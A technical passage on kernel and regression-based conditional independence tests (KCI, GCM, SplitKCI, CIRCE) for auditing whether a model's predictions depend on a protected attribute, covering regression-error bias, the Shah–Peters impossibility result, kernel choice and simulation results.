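The permutation test is again exact at any sample size, provided the auditor shuffles A only within each grade. Pooling the grades makes small ones useful. A grade with two women and two men cannot give a p-value below 1/3 on its own, but three such grades together can give one as low as (1/3)³, or 0.037.

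Shah and Peters proved that no comparable guarantee is possible when X is continuous, unless the auditor makes further assumptions. Dividing the features into bands doesn't solve this. Within a ten-year band of experience, both age and salary still rise with experience, so they remain dependent even if experience explains the whole relationship. Narrower bands leave fewer people in each. Five features with four bands each give 1,024 combinations, or an average of fewer than five employees per combination in a firm of 5,000.

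Equalized odds (Ŷ ⊥ A given Y) can be tested the same way, with Y in place of X. If the model predicts loan defaults, the auditor splits borrowers into those who defaulted and those who repaid, then computes HSIC(Ŷ, A) and shuffles A separately within each group. The calibrated classifier from the previous section fails this test because its predicted risk is 0.5 for one protected group and 0.1 for the other, whether or not the borrower defaulted. For a continuous outcome such as salary, the auditor needs regression, just as for a continuous X.

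### Estimating KCI with regression

Kernel ridge regression estimates the average features at each value of X from employees with similar values. Let K, L and K_X be the kernel matrices for Ŷ, A and X, and let Φ be the matrix whose rows are the employees' features of Ŷ. The fitted features are K_X(K_X + λI)⁻¹Φ, where the ridge parameter λ limits how closely the regression follows the data. Subtracting them from Φ leaves PΦ, with

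P = I − K_X(K_X + λI)⁻¹ = λ(K_X + λI)⁻¹.

Since K = ΦΦᵀ, the residualised kernel matrix is PKP, and the one for A is PLP. The auditor never has to list the features. With M for the matrix of conditioning kernel values, the estimate of KCI is

(1/n²) Σᵢⱼ Mᵢⱼ (PKP)ᵢⱼ (PLP)ᵢⱼ.

If X is the grade and the regression uses the equality kernel, P subtracts n_g/(n_g + λ) times the grade average, where n_g is the number of employees in the grade. With λ = 1, that is 99% of the average in a grade of 100 people but only 80% in a grade of four. Part of the grade's effect therefore stays in the features of both Ŷ and A, where it can be mistaken for dependence. P approaches zero as λ does, so a very small λ removes real dependence along with the effect of X.

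Zhang and colleagues instead combined Ŷ and X into a single variable and regressed the features of the pair on X. With a product kernel, those features are φ(Ŷ) ⊗ ω(X). Since X determines ω(X), subtracting the conditional average leaves (φ(Ŷ) − μ_Ŷ(X)) ⊗ ω(X), so only φ(Ŷ) needs a regression. Pogodin, Schrab and colleagues (2024) explain in *Practical Kernel Tests of Conditional Independence* that it is better to leave ω(X) out of the regression, because kernel ridge regression cannot reproduce the features of X exactly, even from X itself, and its errors are large for unusual values of X.

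Recent versions of the test also fit the regressions on separate data. For the salary model, the auditor could proceed as follows:

1. Freeze the model, and divide the employees into a training part for the regressions and a test part of n people.
2. Choose the kernels k, l and m, such as Gaussian kernels for Ŷ and X and the equality kernel for sex.
3. On the training part, fit one kernel ridge regression from X to the features of Ŷ and another from X to the features of A. Choose the ridge parameter and bandwidth of each by predicting every training employee from the others.
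4. For each pair of test employees, compute the inner product of their residualised features of Ŷ. With W = K_X(test, training) × (K_X(training, training) + λI)⁻¹, the matrix of these products is K(test, test) − W K(training, test) − (W K(training, test))ᵀ + W K(training, training) Wᵀ. Do the same for A.
5. Multiply the two inner products for each pair by m(xᵢ, xⱼ), and average the results over all pairs of different employees.
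6. Give each test employee a random sign, multiply each pair's product by both employees' signs, and average again. Repeat this 999 times, and calculate the p-value from the 1,000 averages as in a permutation test.

Step 4 is simpler when the protected attribute A is sex. The residualised features of A are (A − p(X)) × (−1, 1), where p(X) is the probability that an employee with features X is a woman. The inner product for two employees is therefore 2(aᵢ − p(xᵢ))(aⱼ − p(xⱼ)). The auditor only has to estimate p(X), which any good classifier can do.

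Step 6, called the wild bootstrap, replaces shuffling. Under the null hypothesis, each employee's product of residualised features averages zero, so reversing its sign at random changes neither its average nor its covariances. Zhang and colleagues instead showed that n times the statistic tends to a weighted chi-squared sum, as it does for HSIC, and either simulated that sum or approximated it with a gamma distribution. Their proof works for the true conditional averages, but it is unclear whether it works for estimated ones, a gap that He and colleagues found and Zhang and colleagues acknowledged.

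To get this generality, the auditor may have to choose as many as five kernels: one for Ŷ, one for A, the conditioning kernel, and a kernel on X for each of the two regressions. Zhang and colleagues also found that KCI missed much more dependence than partial correlation when the relationships were linear and the noise was Gaussian.

### The generalised covariance measure

Shah and Peters proposed a test that needs no kernels, the generalised covariance measure (GCM). It multiplies each employee's two residuals and checks whether the products average zero:

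T = √n × mean(UᵢVᵢ) / sd(UᵢVᵢ).

Under conditional independence, T is approximately standard normal in large samples, so the auditor rejects at the 5% level when |T| exceeds 1.96.

This works with any regression method accurate enough. The main requirement is that the product of the two regressions' mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n. Only the product matters because the bias in the average of UᵢVᵢ comes from multiplying the two regressions' errors. A mediocre regression for Ŷ is therefore tolerable if the one for A is good.

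The test does not raise false alarms when the spread of both residuals depends on X, because its denominator is the standard deviation of the products of U and V. The usual partial correlation test instead multiplies the standard deviations of U and V, which is correct only if the residuals are independent. In the example with Ŷ = X·N₁ and A = X·N₂, the products have a variance of 3, but multiplying the two variances gives 1. The partial correlation test therefore rejects about 26% of the time at the 5% level in large samples.

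For a binary attribute, the GCM has a simple interpretation. At each X, the average product is the covariance between Ŷ and A, so

E[UV] = E[ p(X)(1 − p(X)) × (women's average prediction at X − men's average prediction at X) ].

In the earlier example, the firm has equal numbers of juniors and seniors, and women make up 50% of the juniors and 20% of the seniors. If the model predicts €1,000 less for women than for men among juniors and €4,000 less among seniors, then E[UV] = ½(0.25 × −1,000) + ½(0.16 × −4,000) = −€445. Dividing by the average of p(X)(1 − p(X)), which is 0.205, gives a gap of about €2,170. This is less than the simple average of €2,500 because juniors get more weight. Unlike KCI, the GCM shows by its sign which sex the model favours.

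The generalised covariance measure (GCM) has power only if the average product of the residuals U and V is nonzero, so it misses covariances that change sign with X and cancel, as well as any difference that affects only the spread. Scheidegger and colleagues address the first problem by testing whether E[w(X)UV] is zero for some weight function w. One version of their weighted GCM tries several fixed weight functions and combines the results. Another splits the sample, regresses the products UᵢVᵢ on X in one part, and uses the sign of the predicted product as the weight in the other, so that covariances in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling.

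One simulation compared the tests on 1,000 samples of 200 observations in which one variable depended on the other through a mixture of a linear and a squared term. The ordinary generalised covariance measure (GCM) did best when the relationship was nearly linear. It had no power when the relationship was purely quadratic, because the covariance was then proportional to X and averaged zero. The weighted versions still detected the dependence in many samples.

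If the decision and the attribute are both binary, their covariance is zero at every X only under conditional independence, so the version with estimated weights can detect any conditional dependence in a large enough sample. For a continuous prediction such as salary, no choice of weights can detect a difference only in spread, because the covariance is still zero at every X. An auditor can partly address this with a version of the GCM for several variables, which uses the largest |T| across all pairs. Adding Ŷ² and Ŷ³ as extra outputs, each with its own regression on X, makes the test sensitive to some differences in spread and skewness.

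He and colleagues showed that the GCM and its weighted version are almost special cases of KCI. If the kernels on Ŷ and A are linear and the conditioning kernel is w(x)w(x′), the KCI operator is the single number E[w(X)UV], and KCI is its square. The GCM corresponds to w = 1, except that it keeps the sign and divides by a standard error. In this view, a Gaussian conditioning kernel lets KCI use a family of weights at once.

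The following table shows how the methods perform on the examples, assuming exact regressions and large samples. In the last column, the model's predictions have the same average for both sexes at every X but vary more for women.

| Method | Regressed on X | False alarms when Ŷ = X·N₁ and A = X·N₂ | Detects flipped signs | Detects a difference in spread alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial correlation | Ŷ and A, linearly | yes | no | no |
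| HSIC on residuals | Ŷ and A | yes | no | yes |
| GCM | Ŷ and A | no | no | no |
| Weighted GCM | Ŷ and A | no | yes, with suitable weights | no |
| KCI with Gaussian kernels | features of Ŷ and A | no | yes | yes |

### One regression or three

KCI uses two regressions, but one is enough in principle. Daudin also proved that only one of the two functions in his characterisation has to average zero at every X. Pogodin, Deka and colleagues (2022) used this result in *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning* to define the conditional independence regression covariance (CIRCE), the squared norm of

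E[ φ(Ŷ) ⊗ (ψ(A) − μ_A(X)) ⊗ ω(X) ].

The CIRCE operator differs from the KCI operator by the term E[ μ_Ŷ(X) ⊗ (ψ(A) − μ_A(X)) ⊗ ω(X) ]. Given X, the factors μ_Ŷ(X) and ω(X) are fixed and the middle factor has mean zero, so the term is zero. CIRCE and KCI are therefore equal in the population. By the same argument, the auditor can subtract any function of X from φ(Ŷ), not just the conditional mean, without changing this population value.

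CIRCE is designed for training models, where Ŷ changes at every step but A and the conditioning variable do not, so a developer can fit the regression for A once, before training starts. In the CIRCE paper's fairness setting, the conditioning variable is the outcome Y, as equalized odds requires.

The second regression is still useful in a test because the estimate of μ_A(X) is never exact, and its error is a function of X. The raw features of Ŷ also vary with X, so they can correlate with that error and create apparent dependence. Subtracting even a rough estimate of μ_Ŷ(X) removes much of this variation.

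SplitKCI, which Pogodin and colleagues proposed in their 2024 paper, adds a third regression. It uses one regression for one variable and two for the other, each of the two fitted on a separate half of the training data. If A is the variable with two regressions, μ₁ and μ₂, the inner product for employees i and j becomes

⟨ψ(aᵢ) − μ₁(xᵢ), ψ(aⱼ) − μ₂(xⱼ)⟩,

and the rest of the calculation is the same as for KCI. In practice, they average this with the version in which μ₁ and μ₂ swap places. The population value is still KCI, because subtracting any function of X from ψ(A) leaves the operator unchanged as long as the regression for Ŷ is exact. The advantage appears in finite samples. With a single regression for A, the same random error affects both employees in a pair, and multiplying it by itself pushes the statistic upwards. The random errors of μ₁ and μ₂ are independent, so their products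 average zero.

Conditional independence is symmetric, so the auditor can choose which variable gets the single regression. It should be the one with more data, because the validity of the test depends mainly on that regression. In a fairness audit this will often be Ŷ, because the auditor can run the model on any employee whose inputs are on file but may know the ethnicity of only a few. The two regressions for A can be much simpler, such as logistic regressions. Even if they are somewhat wrong, the test can still detect every form of conditional dependence in a large enough sample.

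## Why conditional tests give false alarms or miss dependence

Unless X takes only a few values, every conditional test in the previous section depends on regressions that estimate what X predicts. Errors in those regressions can make a fair model look unfair. When a test misses real dependence, the cause is often a poorly chosen conditioning kernel. Better regressions and kernels help with particular data, but no test can control false alarms for every possible distribution and still detect anything.

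### The impossibility theorem

Shah and Peters proved a limit on conditional tests when X is continuous, such as years of experience measured exactly. If a test's false alarm rate is at most 5% for every continuous distribution in which Ŷ and A are conditionally independent given X, then at any sample size it also rejects at most 5% of the time for every continuous distribution in which Ŷ and A are conditionally dependent given X. An auditor would detect dependence at least as often by ignoring the data and rejecting at random 5% of the time. The theorem also covers binary attributes and variables with known bounds. Shah and Peters credit Arthur Gretton, one of the inventors of HSIC, with conjecturing this result.

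The proof encodes one variable in the digits of another. Suppose a test detects that a firm's predictions depend on sex given experience. We can then round each prediction and write its digits into the decimal expansion of that employee's experience, starting at, say, the thirtieth place. (Shah and Peters use binary digits.) The data barely change, so the test rejects about as often as before. But experience now determines the rounded prediction, so sex adds nothing and the null hypothesis holds. A test with power on the original data must therefore raise false alarms on the altered data.

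He and colleagues give a simpler example. Let D be the thirtieth decimal digit of X, and let Ŷ and A each equal D plus independent standard normal noise. Ŷ and A are then conditionally independent given X. But a regression on X that doesn't isolate that digit explains none of the variation in Ŷ or A, so their residuals have a correlation of 0.89.

Testing ordinary independence avoids this problem because shuffling A gives an exact HSIC test whatever the distributions of R and A. For a conditional test with a continuous X, the auditor has to assume that employees with similar values of X are comparable. The theorem shows that some such assumption is unavoidable, and Shah and Peters conclude that choosing a test requires knowledge of the subject.

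Larger samples don't remove the problem, because for every n, a test with power will raise too many false alarms on some null distribution. The theorem still allows a weaker guarantee, that the false alarm rate approaches 5% for each null distribution separately, however slowly. *Sequential Kernel-based Conditional Independence Testing via Adaptive Betting* (He and Sutherland, 2026) describes the existence of a test with this guarantee as an open question.

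### If the auditor knew the conditional averages

He and colleagues doubt that such an artificial construction explains why conditional tests fail so often in practice. For KCI, they trace the difficulty to a single step, estimating the conditional mean embeddings. If the auditor knew both embeddings and used kernels with values of at most 1, a valid test would be to reject when the unbiased estimate of KCI exceeds

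32 √(ln(1/α) / (n − 1)).

They proved this test's false alarm rate is at most α at every sample size. With Gaussian kernels, its power also tends to 1 against any conditional dependence. This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, because an auditor who knows the embeddings can rule out the distributions that hide one variable in another. But the test is far too conservative to use. At the 5% level, it can't reject until n reaches about 3,070, because its threshold is above 1, the largest value KCI can take.

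Knowing one embedding is also enough if the auditor uses CIRCE instead of KCI. In practice, the auditor has to estimate both embeddings, and the estimation errors affect the statistic.

### How regression errors multiply

Suppose the auditor fits both regressions on separate data. The estimate of the average prediction at X is off by d(X), and the estimate of the share of women is off by e(X). The test then uses U − d(X) and V − e(X) in place of the true residuals U and V. Their product is

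UV − U e(X) − V d(X) + d(X) e(X).

If Ŷ and A are conditionally independent given X, the first three terms each average to zero at every value of X, leaving an apparent covariance of E[d(X) e(X)].

For example, suppose that experience is the only legitimate feature and that it fully explains the difference between men's and women's predictions. A regression that smooths too much pulls both of its estimates towards the overall average:

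| Half of the firm | Average prediction | Estimate | Share of women | Estimate | Product of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| less experienced | €45,000 | €46,000 | 60% | 55% | −€50 |
| more experienced | €55,000 | €54,000 | 40% | 45% | −€50 |

The average product of the residuals is −€50. Dividing by the average of p(X)(1 − p(X)), which is 0.24, gives an apparent gap of about €208 between women and men with the same experience, although the true gap is zero. Across the whole firm, predictions for women average €2,000 less than those for men because women have less experience, and the smoothed regressions leave about a tenth of that difference unexplained.

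The bias would disappear if either regression were exact. It would also disappear from the GCM if the two errors were uncorrelated and averaged zero, for instance because one regression misestimated the effect of experience and the other misestimated the effect of an unrelated feature.

KCI is less forgiving. With linear kernels on Ŷ and A, its population value under the null hypothesis becomes

E[ m(X, X′) × d(X) e(X) × d(X′) e(X′) ],

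where m is the conditioning kernel. With other kernels, d and e are errors in the average features, and inner products replace the ordinary products. Pogodin and colleagues expect both errors to vary smoothly with X. Employees with similar X then have similar errors, so the pairs to which m gives the most weight tend to contribute positive terms. Even if d(X)e(X) is positive in half of the firm and negative in the other half, so that the GCM is unbiased, a KCI test that compares only similar employees will add up the two halves.

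### More test data, more false alarms

With exact regressions, n times the KCI estimate converges to a fixed distribution under the null hypothesis, so the threshold for KCI itself shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The bias from regression errors depends on the training data, not on how many employees the auditor tests, so the threshold eventually falls below the bias as n grows.

In the example, let the predictions have a standard deviation of €8,000 around the average at each level of experience. With linear kernels and a constant conditioning kernel, KCI is the square of the average product, so the bias is 50² = 2,500. The false alarm rates below apply to this version of KCI and to the GCM, which then give the same result:

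| Employees tested | Bias in KCI | 5% threshold | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,500 | 60,500 | 7% |
| 10,000 | 2,500 | 6,050 | 24% |
| 25,000 | 2,500 | 2,420 | 51% |
| 100,000 | 2,500 | 605 | 98% |

A large company that trains its regressions once and then tests every employee would almost certainly fail this audit, although its model treats men and women with the same experience alike.

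Regression errors also make the KCI estimate more variable. He and colleagues show that its variance is

4ν₁/n + 2ν₂/(n(n − 1)).

Here ν₂ measures the overall spread of the products of residualised features, and ν₁ is zero under the null hypothesis if the regressions are exact. The standard deviation then shrinks as 1/n. With regression errors, ν₁ is generally positive and the standard deviation shrinks only as 1/√n, so it too outgrows the threshold. To keep the false alarm rate at or below ρ, they prove that it is enough for the threshold on n × KCI to be at least

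n × bias + √((1 − ρ)/ρ) × the standard deviation of n × KCI.

At ρ = 0.05 the square root is about 4.4, though 1.645 is enough if the estimate is approximately normal. An auditor can't use this formula to correct the threshold, because the bias is unknown, but it shows how accurate the regressions must be. Both the bias and ν₁ have to shrink faster than 1/n, and with bounded kernels ν₁ does so whenever the bias does.

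Shah and Peters's condition for the GCM is that the product of the two mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n. This holds if each error shrinks faster than 1/√n, which is fairly easy to achieve when X is one feature and harder when X contains many. With ten features, at least one of the two regression functions must have roughly five derivatives, unless it has a simpler structure, such as a linear dependence on a few of the features.

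### What splitting the data changes

Fitting the regressions on employees who are not in the test data makes the errors d and e independent of the test noise, so the two middle terms of the product above average zero. The term d(X)e(X) remains, even if the two regressions are trained on different employees from each other, because both can smooth too much in the same places. He et al. warn that sample splitting alone does not solve the problem.

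Splitting can make the GCM perform worse. Shah and Peters usually recommend computing its residuals on the same employees used to fit the regressions, because errors on those employees tend to be smaller than errors on new ones. They use splitting mainly to prove results about power.

SplitKCI divides the data further and fits two regressions for the protected attribute on separate halves. To compare its bias with KCI's, Pogodin and colleagues split the regression error into systematic error from smoothing, which is the same on average in every training sample, and random error from the particular employees sampled. Under the null hypothesis, KCI's bias involves both kinds of error, while SplitKCI's involves only the systematic error. All of the errors in the salary example come from smoothing, so SplitKCI would not remove them.

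For both tests, Pogodin and colleagues bound the bias by a constant times

N_A^(−r) × N_Ŷ^(−r),

where N_A and N_Ŷ are the numbers of training employees for the two variables. The rate r is ½ at best. It falls to ⅓ when the kernel on X is more complex, and approaches zero as the relationship between X and the average features becomes rougher. The bound for KCI contains a constant of more than 5,000 where the one for SplitKCI has 2, although they consider the large constant unlikely to be tight. Halving the data costs little by comparison. It raises the bound on the systematic part by a factor of 2^r, or at most 1.41.

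The bound also shows why extra data on one variable helps, since a larger N_Ŷ reduces the bias even if N_A stays the same. But even at the best rate, halving the error of a single regression takes 16 times as much training data.

He and colleagues suggest another partial remedy, which is to centre the kernel matrices of the residualised features, as HSIC does. This removes an error that is the same for everyone, such as underestimating every average by €1,000. In the salary example the errors already average zero across the firm, so centring wouldn't help.

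### Conditioning on a summary of X

Legitimate features may include text, such as performance reviews, which the auditor has to convert into a list of numbers (an embedding) before running a regression. Information that the embedding loses can cause the same bias as a regression error. Thams and Lundborg (2026), in *Embedding-Bias in Conditional Independence Testing*, derive its exact size for a test based on the correlation between residuals. Suppose the full reviews would explain a share R²_Ŷ of the variance in the predictions that remains after conditioning on the embedding, and a share R²_A of the remaining variance in the protected attribute. If Ŷ and A are conditionally independent given the full reviews, the residuals still have a correlation of

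|λ| × √(R²_Ŷ × R²_A),

where λ is the correlation between the two parts that the embedding misses.

With shares of 10% and 4%, the residuals have a correlation of 0.063 if the embedding misses the same information for both variables (λ = 1). A test at the 5% level with 1,000 employees would then reject about half the time. If the embedding misses unrelated information for each variable, λ is zero and this test stays valid, though a test sensitive to every form of dependence might still reject.

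An auditor can't determine the full size of the bias from the data. Thams and Lundborg therefore have the auditor declare the largest plausible value of √(R²_Ŷ × R²_A) in advance, and reject the null hypothesis only if the correlation is significantly above that value. Using a richer embedding can show that the declared value is too low, but can't confirm that it is high enough. When they generated text with a language model so that the null hypothesis held exactly, every embedding they tried, including the model's own internal states, biased the ordinary test.

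### Dependence that changes sign

Conditional tests can also miss real dependence, even when the regressions are perfect. In the previous section's example from He and colleagues, the conditional correlation between age and predicted salary was sin(X), where X is a standardised measure of experience. More generally, let the correlation be sin(βX), where a larger β makes it change sign more often. The average covariance is zero for every β, so the GCM cannot detect this dependence.

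KCI can detect this dependence if the bandwidth ℓ of the conditioning kernel is suitable. With the same kernels and noise variance as before, He and colleagues derive

KCI = ½ exp(−β²) × √(ℓ²/(ℓ² + 2)) × (exp(2β²/(ℓ² + 2)) − 1).

The square root goes to zero as ℓ does, and the last factor goes to zero as ℓ grows. The formula gives these values:

| Bandwidth ℓ | KCI when β = 1 | KCI when β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
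| 0.1 | 0.022 | 0.034 |
| 0.3 | 0.061 | 0.070 |
| 1 | 0.101 | 0.014 |
| 3 | 0.033 | 0.0002 |
| 10 | 0.004 | 0.00001 |

When β is 3, the correlation changes sign about once per standard deviation of experience, and a bandwidth of 1 loses most of the signal. The best bandwidth is on the order of 1/β, which can be much shorter than the bandwidth that predicts salary well. For example, salary may rise steadily over a career while the model favours older employees just before each promotion round and younger ones just after it. An auditor who reuses the regression's kernel as the conditioning kernel could miss this pattern.

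### Choosing the conditioning kernel

He and colleagues choose a bandwidth by adapting the method Xu and colleagues used for HSIC. They look for the kernel with the highest KCI/σ, where σ/√n is the standard deviation of the KCI estimate under conditional dependence. The search uses gradient descent on the training employees, and the test then runs on the others. They tune only the conditioning kernel, because changing the kernels on Ŷ or A would require refitting the regressions.

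For HSIC, searching for a bandwidth on part of the data can't raise the false alarm rate, because the permutation test on the remaining data is exact for any kernel. A conditional test lacks this guarantee because the covariance between the estimated residuals at each X equals the true conditional covariance plus d(X)e(X), the product of the regression errors, and the search can't separate the two. Under the null hypothesis the true conditional covariance is zero, so the search favours the bandwidth that makes the test most sensitive to the regression errors.

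Testing on new employees doesn't help, because the fixed regressions produce the same errors there. The search therefore increases power when dependence exists, but it can also cause more false alarms under independence. The weighted GCM has the same weakness when it learns its weights by predicting the sign of each product of residuals, because it can learn the sign of d(X)e(X) instead.

Researchers disagree about how to make the bandwidth search reliable. Wang et al., who independently proposed a similar method in 2025, recommend trying a fixed grid of bandwidths because they consider gradient-based tuning unstable when the regressions are biased. He et al. reply that gradient descent works well once the regressions are accurate, and that inaccurate regressions are the real problem. If He et al. are right, a grid limits how far the search can go but leaves the bias in place. An auditor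 who can't improve the regressions would do better to fix the bandwidth in advance and accept some loss of power.

### Setting the threshold

Auditors have three common ways to set KCI's threshold. The first is to estimate the weights in the chi-squared sum. *Approximate Kernel-based Conditional Independence Tests for Fast Non-Parametric Causal Discovery* (2017) recommends treating Imhof's method, a numerical procedure for such sums, as exact because it has error bounds. The second, faster way is the gamma approximation, which Zhang and colleagues carried over from HSIC. *A Kernel-Based Test for Multi-Way Conditional Independence* (2026) still uses it. The third is the wild bootstrap.

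All three methods approximate the distribution the KCI statistic would have if the regressions were exact. Imhof's method can compute the chi-squared sum to any precision, but that sum has the wrong distribution when the regressions are biased. The wild bootstrap fails for a similar reason, because its random signs make the bootstrap values average zero whatever the regression errors, while the statistic remains biased.

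Pogodin et al. switched to the wild bootstrap after the gamma approximation gave incorrect p-values in preliminary experiments. They suspect that regression errors distorted the estimated mean and variance, since the approximation had worked well in earlier studies. He et al. describe the gamma approximation as conservative, with fewer false alarms than the wild bootstrap but much less power. An auditor comparing two published KCI tests therefore has to check how each test's threshold was set as well as which kernels were used.

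Pogodin and colleagues also proved that the wild bootstrap is valid in large samples, even with estimated regressions, and that its power tends to 1. Their theorem requires the training samples to grow faster than n^(1/r), which is n² at the best rate and n³ when r is ⅓. Taken literally as sample sizes, these would be a million or a billion training employees for 1,000 test employees. The requirement is probably stricter than necessary, because the proof controls each regression separately and doesn't use the fact that their errors multiply. If both training samples have the same size, the bias bound shrinks faster than 1/n once that size grows faster than n^(1/(2r)), which is n at the best rate, so the training samples still have to outgrow the test sample.

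Some tests avoid regression by shuffling A among employees with similar values of X. He and colleagues argue that this amounts to estimating the conditional averages from each employee's nearest neighbours. The shuffling also requires the whole distribution of A to change slowly with X, whereas kernel regression needs only the average features to change slowly.

### Simulating the protected attribute

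The conditional randomization test replaces shuffling with simulation. It needs a model of A given X, which for sex is the function p(X):

1. Compute a statistic, such as KCI or the covariance between Ŷ and A − p(X).
2. Draw an artificial sex for each employee, with probability p(X) of being a woman, and leave Ŷ and X unchanged.
3. Recompute the statistic, and repeat step 2 until there are 999 artificial values.
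4. Calculate the p-value as in a permutation test.

If p(X) is exactly right, the artificial data follow the null hypothesis and the test is valid at every sample size, with any statistic. p(X) is exactly right when the auditor controls A, for instance by assigning men's and women's names at random to test applications, which sets p(X) to ½.

For real employees, the auditor has to estimate p(X), so the artificial data will differ slightly from what the null hypothesis implies. He and Sutherland point out that a test with enough data, or a sensitive enough statistic, will detect this difference and reject a true null hypothesis. In the salary example, suppose the auditor draws women with probabilities of 55% and 45% instead of 60% and 40%, and uses the covariance between the predictions and A − p(X) as the statistic. The covariance then has a bias of −€250, and the false alarm rate with 1,000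 employees is about 39%. The regression for Ŷ is therefore still useful when the auditor simulates A. If the auditor first subtracts its imperfect estimate of the average prediction, the bias falls to −€50 and the false alarm rate to about 7%.

Errors in p(X) are even more harmful when an auditor monitors a model continuously, because every new batch of decisions is another chance to reject. He and Sutherland propose a sequential version of KCI for this. The auditor starts with a notional stake of 1, bets part of it against the null hypothesis on each batch, and rejects at the 5% level if the stake ever reaches 20. If no bet is profitable on average under the null hypothesis, the probability of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%. To allow for chance fluctuations and the limit on losses, He and Sutherland subtract a margin from each payoff. The guarantee is exact only if the auditor calculates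 that margin from the true null distribution. In practice, they approximate that distribution with a normal distribution and estimate the conditional averages from earlier batches.

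## Simulations in which the true dependence is known

An auditor who rejects conditional independence on real data cannot check whether the rejection was a false alarm. In a simulation, the researcher writes the rule that generates the data and therefore knows whether Ŷ and A are independent given X. The share of simulated data sets in which the test rejects independence estimates its false alarm rate if they are independent and its power if they are not. Most of the simulations below come from general research on conditional independence, so Ŷ, A and X are abstract numbers instead of salaries, sexes and job grades. The tests use the 5% level unless stated otherwise.

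These estimates need many repetitions. If a test's true false alarm rate is 5%, the observed rate will usually fall between 1% and 10% with 100 repetitions, and between 3.6% and 6.4% with 1,000.

### The first KCI experiments

When Zhang and colleagues introduced KCI, they tested it on samples of 200 and 400 observations with one to five features in X, and repeated each setting 1,000 times. They generated Ŷ and A by passing the features through random mixtures of linear, cubic and S-shaped functions, adding separate noise to each, and transforming the sums again. In one design only one feature affected Ŷ and A, and in the other all of them did. To create conditional dependence, they added the same random variable to both Ŷ and A.

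KCI's false alarm rates were very close to the 1% and 5% targets, although the gamma approximation produced slightly too many false alarms. KCI missed more dependence with each extra feature in X, but the share it missed quickly approached zero as the sample grew from 200 to 400. An older kernel test based on shuffling did much worse, raising too many false alarms even with one feature and soon missing nearly all of the dependence with more than three.

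Careful tuning probably helped KCI. Fixed settings worked well for one or two features, but Zhang and colleagues recommend tuning each regression separately when there are more. Later studies with harder data found many more false alarms.

### Scarce training data

Pogodin and colleagues designed simulations in which X explains almost all the variation in Ŷ and A. In the simplest one, X is a random point on a circle of radius 1, and Ŷ and A each equal X plus a little noise, so X explains 99% of the variance of both. In the dependent version, Ŷ and A share the noise in their first coordinate. In a second simulation, they square the noise in A. This makes the dependence harder to find because the two variables' residuals in that coordinate are uncorrelated, even though the shared noise determines both.

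Pogodin and colleagues ran each test on 100 observations and trained the regressions on separate data. They gave CIRCE 200 test observations because it needs no regression for A. In the standard setting, they increased the training data for both variables together from 100 to 1,000 observations. In the setting with auxiliary data, they increased only the training data for Ŷ and kept the training data for A at 100 observations. For each setting, they drew 100 training sets and ran the test on 100 test sets per training set.

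| Test | Simple noise: false alarms | Simple noise: power | Squared noise: false alarms | Squared noise: power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KCI | too many with auxiliary data for Ŷ only | nearly 100% | more than SplitKCI in both settings | high |
| SplitKCI | approach 5% faster than the other kernel tests | nearly 100% | reach 5% only when both training sets grow | high |
| CIRCE | reach 5% only with 1,000 training observations for Ŷ | falls to about 10% | – | – |
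| GCM | about 5% with 100 training observations | nearly 100% | well controlled | almost none |

CIRCE's power fell because it used A itself instead of the residual of A. X accounts for nearly all of the variation in A, and that variation masked the shared noise. The GCM did well on the simple noise, where the residuals are correlated, but failed on the squared noise, where they are not.

Some of KCI's apparent power against the squared noise comes from bias caused by regression errors. Pogodin and colleagues found that KCI and SplitKCI missed slightly more dependence as the training data grew, because this bias shrank and produced fewer rejections.

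A third simulation stretched the circle unevenly, so that only the direction of X from the centre affected Ŷ and A. With Gaussian kernels and auxiliary data for Ŷ only, both KCI and SplitKCI raised too many false alarms. The researchers then used prediction error on the training data to choose among several kernels for the regression on A, including some that ignore distance from the centre. SplitKCI's false alarm rate then fell to 5%, but KCI's still did not.

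They also tried RBPT2, which tests whether Ŷ helps predict A once X is known. It fits a prediction g of A from Ŷ and X, fits a second prediction h of g from X alone, and compares their squared errors as predictions of A. Regression errors made the test reject too rarely. Under conditional independence, errors in g make it slightly worse than h, so the difference in squared errors averages −E[(g − h)²] instead of zero. Adding E[(g − h)²] back corrected the false alarm rate. Against the squared noise, the corrected test almost never rejected when g was a linear regression. With more flexible regressions, it still missed 20% to 40% of the dependent data sets in some settings.

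### Dependence that changes sign

The GCM also fails when positive and negative dependence cancel. He and colleagues simulated this with a single standard normal feature X, setting one variable to cos(X) and the other to exp(X), each with noise of standard deviation 0.1. In the dependent version, the two noise terms had correlation sin(βX), as in the previous section. All the tests used 200 test observations and linear kernels on Ŷ and A.

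They first varied the bandwidth of KCI's conditioning kernel, with 500 repetitions. The false alarm rate rose sharply at some bandwidths when the regressions had only 200 training observations, but stayed under control at every bandwidth when they had 1,000. Power depended heavily on the bandwidth and closely followed the theoretical ratio of KCI to its standard deviation.

They then compared three tests at β = 3, with 100 repetitions. The GCM raised few false alarms but failed to detect the dependence. Standard KCI also often missed it, whereas KCI with a conditioning kernel tuned for power rarely did. False alarms became rarer for both versions of KCI as the training data grew.

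*Testing conditional independence under isotonicity* (2025) compares the GCM with three other tests, including in two simulations where the average conditional covariance is also zero. It reports that the GCM had no power in either, and that a conditional randomization test had a similar weakness. The projected covariance measure, which learns a transformation of one variable before computing the covariance, had high power in both. The paper's own test, PairSwap-ICI, assumes that one variable tends to rise with X, as predicted salary might with experience. When that assumption held, PairSwap-ICI was the only one of the four tests that both controlled false alarms and had competitive power in every simulation. However, it needed larger samples than the others to reach high power in a linear simulation with normal noise.

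### Shared and separate features

He and colleagues also simulated three independent features, again with 200 training observations, 200 test observations and 100 repetitions. In one scenario, the same feature determined the average of Ŷ, the average of A and the correlation between their noise terms. In the other, a different feature determined each of the three. In a salary audit, the first scenario could arise if experience predicted both age and salary, and the model also treated older employees differently depending on their experience. With Gaussian kernels, β = 2 and a tuned conditioning kernel, KCI had these error rates:

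| Scenario | False alarms | Missed dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Shared feature | 21% | 0% |
| Separate features | 10% | 8% |

The 21% false alarm rate is clearly too high. It is less certain that the 10% rate is too high, because a test with a true rate of 5% would give at least 10 false alarms in 100 repetitions about 3% of the time.

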